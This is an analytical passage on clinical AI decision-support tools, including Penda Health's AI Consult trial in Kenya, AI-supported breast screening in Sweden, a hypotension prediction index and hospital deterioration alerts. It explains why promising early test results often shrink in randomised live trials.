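The Kenyan trial from earlier sections used AI Consult, a tool that Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built into its medical record system. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and an internship but is not a doctor. When the clinician finishes typing in a field such as the diagnosis, AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge, but they can leave their decision unchanged.

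The earliest evidence came from testing language models in general on written cases. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) notes that leading models often outperform physicians on such tests, which leave out the difficulties of putting a tool into a working clinic. To assess the first version of AI Consult, which ran only when a clinician clicked a button, Penda's quality team reviewed its responses for 100 real visits. The team rated 85 responses good or outstanding and 14 neutral, and found none unsafe. One visit had too few notes to judge. But clinicians used that version in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice, so Penda rebuilt it to run in the background.

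Korom and colleagues then studied 39,849 visits during the rollout of the new version at 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians in each clinic to have the tool. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had it, rated the records of 5,666 visits. The table gives the results from 1 March onwards. The error rates are calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

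| Type of error | Visits with an error, without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

Physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed. They agreed on whether there was a treatment error about 61% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance (a kappa of 0.22). Because the raters were blinded, their disagreement should not favour either group, and it probably made the gains look smaller.

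A more serious problem is that the raters saw only the records. If AI Consult reminds a clinician to write down a symptom the patient has already mentioned, the visit looks better on paper but the patient gets the same care. The largest reduction was in errors of history and examination, where one would expect better note-taking to matter most. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the tool group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and fewer than 40% of patients answered.

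The researchers also had language models grade the records. Treatment errors fell by 21.5% in GPT-4.1's grading, compared with 12.7% in the physicians', and history errors fell by 46.5%, compared with 31.8%. A developer who relied on the automated grades would have expected a considerably larger benefit than the physicians found. OpenAI, which makes both GPT-4.1 and the model used in AI Consult, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

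### The randomised trial

The trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* began on 22 April 2025, four days after the rollout study ended. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned the patients, and Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing whether the clinician had the tool.

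Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI Consult and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), where a value below 1 favours the tool. But the raw rates slightly favour the control group, with an unadjusted odds ratio of about 1.08.

The two figures differ because the adjusted one allows for differences between clinics and between clinicians, and the two groups had very different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the tool group and 401 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics regardless of what the clinician does, and the tool group has more patients there, the raw comparison makes the tool look worse than it is. The same reversal appeared in the earlier example of a drug that helped both mild and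 severe cases but looked harmful overall because most patients who got it were severe cases.

This kind of confounding could easily arise by chance despite randomisation, because the researchers randomised 103 clinicians, not thousands of patients, which made a large imbalance more likely. Splitting the clinicians within each clinic, as Penda had done in the earlier rollout, would have reduced the risk, but the trial report doesn't mention this step. Uneven clinics are therefore the most likely reason for the reversal, although differences between individual clinicians may have contributed.

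The adjusted figure is the better estimate. It corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more, so it is compatible with no effect. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average across clinics.

### Rare failures

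The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. The control group's rate was 2.0%, as they had assumed, yet they attribute the imprecise result partly to a lower failure rate than expected. The plan's weak point was the size of the benefit it assumed, since few interventions in primary care could halve treatment failure.

If the tool really cuts failures from 20 to 15 per 1,000, a trial of this size had only about a one in three chance of producing a significant result. An 80% chance would require about 16,000 patients per arm, according to the sample-size formula given earlier and the researchers' own allowance for patients who share a clinician. The most serious outcomes, death and hospital admission, affected only 14 patients in the tool group and 17 in the control group, so detecting a modest difference in them could take more than 100,000 patients.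 The trial was also too small to rule out rare harms, although reviewers attributed none of the serious events to the tool.

### Better notes, and advice that clinicians half followed

The improvement in records carried over to the trial. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating from the family physicians were 74% higher with the tool for the diagnosis, 71% higher for the treatment plan and 68% higher for the completeness of the notes. This is stronger evidence than the 2025 result because the raters were independent Kenyan doctors and OpenAI had no role in the analysis, although these raters, like the earlier ones, were judging records.

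Measures that depended less on the wording of the notes showed little change. Among patients with a fever, 42% of the tool group and 46% of the control group received correct antibiotic treatment, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Malaria prescriptions, new diagnoses of high blood pressure and care for malnourished children showed no clear differences either. Some of these groups were small (315 patients for the antibiotic comparison), so the trial could have missed a real improvement. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the four cents it cost to run the model, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

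Patients might have benefited more if clinicians had followed the advice in the red alerts more closely. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and judged about 92% of the advice to be safe and appropriate and about 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the panel thought their response was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Members of the public in Bean and colleagues' experiment also often failed to make full use of sound advice.

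Full adherence is a strict measure, though. A clinician who stops a wrongly prescribed drug but skips a recommended blood test has not fully adhered, even though the patient may have received most of the benefit. Korom and colleagues found that some clinicians wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, when the advice was awkward to act on.

The 2025 study also shows how much a tool's benefit depends on persuading clinicians to use it. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3% and was not statistically significant. Penda then appointed champions at each clinic, coached clinicians and showed them how their response to red alerts compared with their colleagues'. In the following weeks, the reduction was 12.7%. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the tool group and stayed at about 40% in the other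 group. Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because during the first month Penda also fixed a fault that had slowed the software when many clinicians used it at once.

The two studies tested somewhat different interventions. The 2025 study measured the tool together with a campaign to promote it. The trial team added no incentives for clinicians to follow the advice, so the trial was closer to what a clinic would get by just switching the tool on.

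The earlier rollout may also have improved care in the trial's control group. By the end of the 2025 study, clinicians with the tool triggered a red alert at the first attempt in 35% of visits, down from 45%, so they seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes. The trial started days later in the same clinics, with a new random assignment. Some of its control clinicians had probably used AI Consult for weeks, and anything they had learned from it would have made the two groups more similar.

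### Breast screening, where most of the early promise held

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Some cancers still appear after a clear result and before the next screening. These interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening.

AI software could save radiologists' time by picking out the mammograms that need only one reader, or none. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* tested the use of no reader on 2,652 old mammograms, with a program that scores each one from 1 to 10. Skipping every mammogram that scored 5 or less would have cut the radiologists' reading by 47%, but the skipped mammograms included 7% of the cancers. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* describes a simulation by Balta and colleagues in which one radiologist instead of two read the mammograms scoring 1 to 7. This reduced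 the workload by 32.6% without missing any cancer that the screening programme had found.

The software might also help radiologists notice cancers they would otherwise miss. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran the program Transpara on the earlier, supposedly clear mammograms of 429 women who later had an interval cancer. They counted a cancer as avoidable only if it was visible in hindsight and the software had marked the right spot. By that standard, 19.3% of the cancers were avoidable if the software flagged the most suspicious 10% of all mammograms, and 4.7% if it flagged only the top 1%. They called this a theoretical estimate because a radiologist may still dismiss a mark.

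MASAI, a trial led by some of the same researchers, then randomised 105,934 Swedish women. In the AI group, one radiologist read mammograms that the AI scored 1 to 9 and two read those it scored 10, with suspicious areas marked on the screen. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the interval cancers.

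| | Earlier tests on old mammograms | MASAI |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' workload | 33% lower if scores 1 to 7 get one reader | 44% lower with one reader for scores 1 to 9 |
| Cancers found at screening | None of the known cancers missed | 6.4 per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without AI |
| Interval cancers | 5% to 19% potentially avoidable | 1.55 per 1,000, against 1.76 without AI (12% lower) |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | Not comparable | 98.5% in both groups |

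The reduction in readings could be predicted without simulating human behaviour, because the software's score alone determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. The software's makers calibrate it so that about one mammogram in ten gets a score of 10. If two radiologists read those and one reads the rest, there are about 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a reduction of 45%. The trial found a reduction of 44%.

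The effect on interval cancers depended on the radiologists, and the trial is less conclusive about it. Interval cancers fell by 12%, which is within the range that Lång and colleagues had estimated, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Gommers and colleagues had set out to show only that interval cancers would not rise by more than 20% when most mammograms had a single reader, and the 18% upper limit narrowly met that test.

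Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the comparison group, a difference of 76. Interval cancers, which appear before the next screening, differed by only about 11, with 82 in the AI group and 93 in the comparison group. Most of the extra cancers found at screening would therefore not have appeared before the next one. Some would presumably have been found at a later round, and finding those early may help. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women were overdiagnosed and treated unnecessarily.

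Most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, treats this as a sign of real benefit, but small cancers that have not spread are also the most likely to be harmless. A fall in cancers at the AI group's next screening would be better evidence that radiologists had found them early. The same doubt applies to the trial's rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5%. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so finding harmless cancers also raises it.

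Even so, this is the best match between early and live results among the cases here. The software read the same kind of image in both settings, a biopsy could settle whether a woman had cancer, and the trial was very large. But the result applies to only one way of using the software. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, which reports the GEMINI study, describes live use in which AI prompted an additional reading. This found more cancers but increased the workload by 6% and recalls by 11.3%. The researchers also modelled using AI in place of the second reader in some cases, which would have cut the workload by 44% and missed one cancer.

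### Predicting low blood pressure during surgery

The Hypotension Prediction Index is commercial software that warns anaesthetists before a patient's blood pressure drops too low. It uses 23 features of the pressure wave in an artery to estimate the chance that mean pressure will fall below 65 mmHg within minutes. *Artificial Intelligence in Anaesthesiology* reports that in early validation its sensitivity and specificity were above 80% for predictions up to 15 minutes ahead.

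Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025) write in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* that the reliability of the validation studies is debated, and that it is unclear whether an ordinary blood pressure reading could predict hypotension as well as the index does.

The choice of test readings can greatly change how accurate a predictor looks. Suppose testers compare 100 readings from just before a patient's pressure fell too low, 85 of which are below 72, with 300 readings from patients whose pressure stayed above 75. The simple rule "warn if pressure is below 72" would have a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 100%. If the testers then add 200 readings between 65 and 75 that did not lead to low pressure, 120 of them below 72, specificity falls to 76% and fewer than half of the warnings are correct. An anaesthetist would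 see all these readings during an operation, so a test that leaves out the middle ones makes any predictor look too good, including plain blood pressure.

*Hypotension prediction index for prevention of intraoperative hypotension* reports a randomised trial in 60 patients. Its outcome combined how far blood pressure fell below 65 mmHg with how long it stayed there, averaged over the operation. The median was 0.02 mmHg with the index and 0.37 mmHg without it. In an operation of about eight hours, typical for this trial, that is like spending two minutes at 60 mmHg instead of 36 minutes.

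The difference is large, but the trial's design favoured the index. Staff in the index group began treatment when the software predicted low pressure, while staff in the control group waited until pressure had fallen below 65. Some low pressure in the control group was therefore unavoidable. The trial shows that treating earlier reduces low pressure, but not whether the software was necessary. A third group, treated whenever pressure fell below about 72, would have helped to answer that question.

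*Year in Review 2025* describes a trial by Habicher and colleagues that bears on whether avoiding low blood pressure protects patients' organs. Among 150 people having lung surgery, the index group had fewer and shorter episodes of low pressure, but five of 75 developed kidney injury, against three of 71 in the control group. Eight cases are far too few to show whether using the index affects kidney injury, although the review presents this as a negative result. Detecting a fall from 6% to 4% would take about 1,900 patients per arm.

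Regulators had already approved software of this kind when *PeriOperative Quality Initiative (POQI) international consensus statement on perioperative arterial pressure management* concluded in 2024 that its clinical benefit was uncertain. One small trial had found less hypotension with the index, but a larger one had not, and there were no robust trials of outcomes that matter to patients.

### Two hospital studies from 2026

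RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, uses a score called the Epic Deterioration Index to find patients who are getting worse. The software updates the score every 15 minutes. When a patient's score reaches the highest-risk band, it alerts a rapid response team of specialists who can come to the bedside. Staff first checked how often alerts fired at one hospital and whether they fired for the right patients. They found the tool too sensitive and adjusted it, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

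Nahass and colleagues then compared 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals before and after the alerts began. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, while the share of hospital stays with a rapid response team visit rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. The rise in visits shows that staff acted on the alerts, which makes the tool a believable cause of the drop in deaths.

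But the study was not randomised. The odds of dying were 24% lower in the raw data and 18% lower after the researchers adjusted for patients' risk, so differences in recorded risk explain about a quarter of the apparent effect. Unrecorded differences could explain more. The hospitals also trained their staff and changed how the teams worked, and one of the senior researchers credited the reduction to "the partnership around the algorithm", not the algorithm. A hospital that bought only the score therefore has little reason to expect the same result. Randomising the order in which the hospitals started would have made the evidence much stronger at little extra cost.

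The second study, summarised in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026), tested SHAKED, a tool built from several language models, in a busy emergency department. The four-week trial included 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. Experts judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, and the researchers found no harm. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

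Doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the four-week study. Use also fell within each shift, with the odds of opening the tool dropping by 28% for every extra hour a doctor had worked. A doctor with an 80% chance of using it at the start of a shift would have about a 52% chance after four hours and a 22% chance after eight. Yesil blames exhaustion, which fits the fall within shifts, but use may also have fallen over the four weeks because the novelty wore off or because doctors had learned when the tool was worth opening. They were much more likely to use it for radiology consultations.

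Testing the outputs alone could not have predicted this. A small early study was the right way to find it, because a large trial would have cost far more and the same pattern would have diluted any benefit.

### Why early and live results differ

A tool can disappoint in a live trial for several different reasons, each of which leaves its own signs.

| Cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
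| Data | Accuracy has already fallen in a silent trial |
| Use by clinicians | The advice is good, but staff ignore it, miss it or get it too late |
| Choice of outcome | The measure used in early tests improves, but patients do no better even in a large trial |
| Statistical power | The confidence interval includes both a worthwhile benefit and none |
| Better ordinary care | The control group does better than the patients in the old records |

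Data problems caused most of the losses in the silent trials described earlier, but they explain little about these cases. The experts found nearly all the advice from AI Consult and SHAKED acceptable, and clinicians' use of both tools clearly mattered. The AI Consult trial and the lung-surgery trial also had too little statistical power to show whether serious outcomes changed. For the Hypotension Prediction Index, the choice of outcome may be decisive, but nobody can tell until a trial is large enough to rule out low power as the explanation.

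A tool can prevent only the mistakes that clinicians still make, so it has less to add where ordinary care is already good. Before AI Consult, Penda had introduced simpler software with fixed rules, alongside other efforts to improve quality, and adherence to guidelines had risen from 40% to over 90% within a year. A clinic without that history might gain more from AI Consult, but it might also lack the fast records system and coaching that made the tool usable. In before-and-after studies, however, improvement in ordinary care makes the tool look better, because there is no control group to show that care would have improved anyway.

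These causes multiply. Suppose treatment fails in 20 of every 1,000 patients, and half of those failures result from an avoidable mistake. The tool spots 80% of the mistakes, clinicians correct half of the ones it spots, and the correction comes in time to help half of those patients. The number of failures prevented per 1,000 patients is:

20 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2

A tool might catch 80% of mistakes in an early test, yet reduce failures in live use only from 20 to 18 per 1,000 patients. A trial would need about 73,000 patients per arm to detect that difference, and more after allowing for patients who share a clinician. If clinicians corrected every mistake the tool caught, it would prevent four failures per 1,000, and about 17,000 patients per arm would be enough. Raising the share of mistakes it catches from 80% to 100% would help much less. For a tool that is already fairly accurate,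 improving how staff use it may therefore do more for patients than improving the model, and it also makes the benefit easier to prove.

### The tools that never reach a trial

All these tools had done well enough in early tests for someone to fund a live study. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices in Lunde's count had a registered prospective trial. Developers drop many tools long before a live trial, so nobody finds out how those tools would have performed in one.

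This makes it hard to judge how well early tests predict live results. Suppose developers build 100 tools, of which 30 would help patients. An early test passes 80% of the useful tools and 30% of the useless ones, so 24 useful and 21 useless tools go on to trials. Just over half of the trials succeed, so the early test looks hardly better than chance. But the test also rejected 49 useless tools and only six useful ones, which the published trials don't show because they cover only the tools that passed.

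Choosing tools by their early results also exaggerates those results, as it does when developers keep the best of 500 versions of one tool. Tools that pass will tend to score lower in a live trial even if the data, patients and staff are the same.

The places that run trials are unusual too. Penda had years of experience with decision support, and RWJBarnabas spent several years preparing its hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where the software points to something in an image and researchers have run randomised trials. Those results are little help in predicting how well a tool that recommends vasopressor doses will work, because it has to be right every few hours about a patient whose condition is changing.
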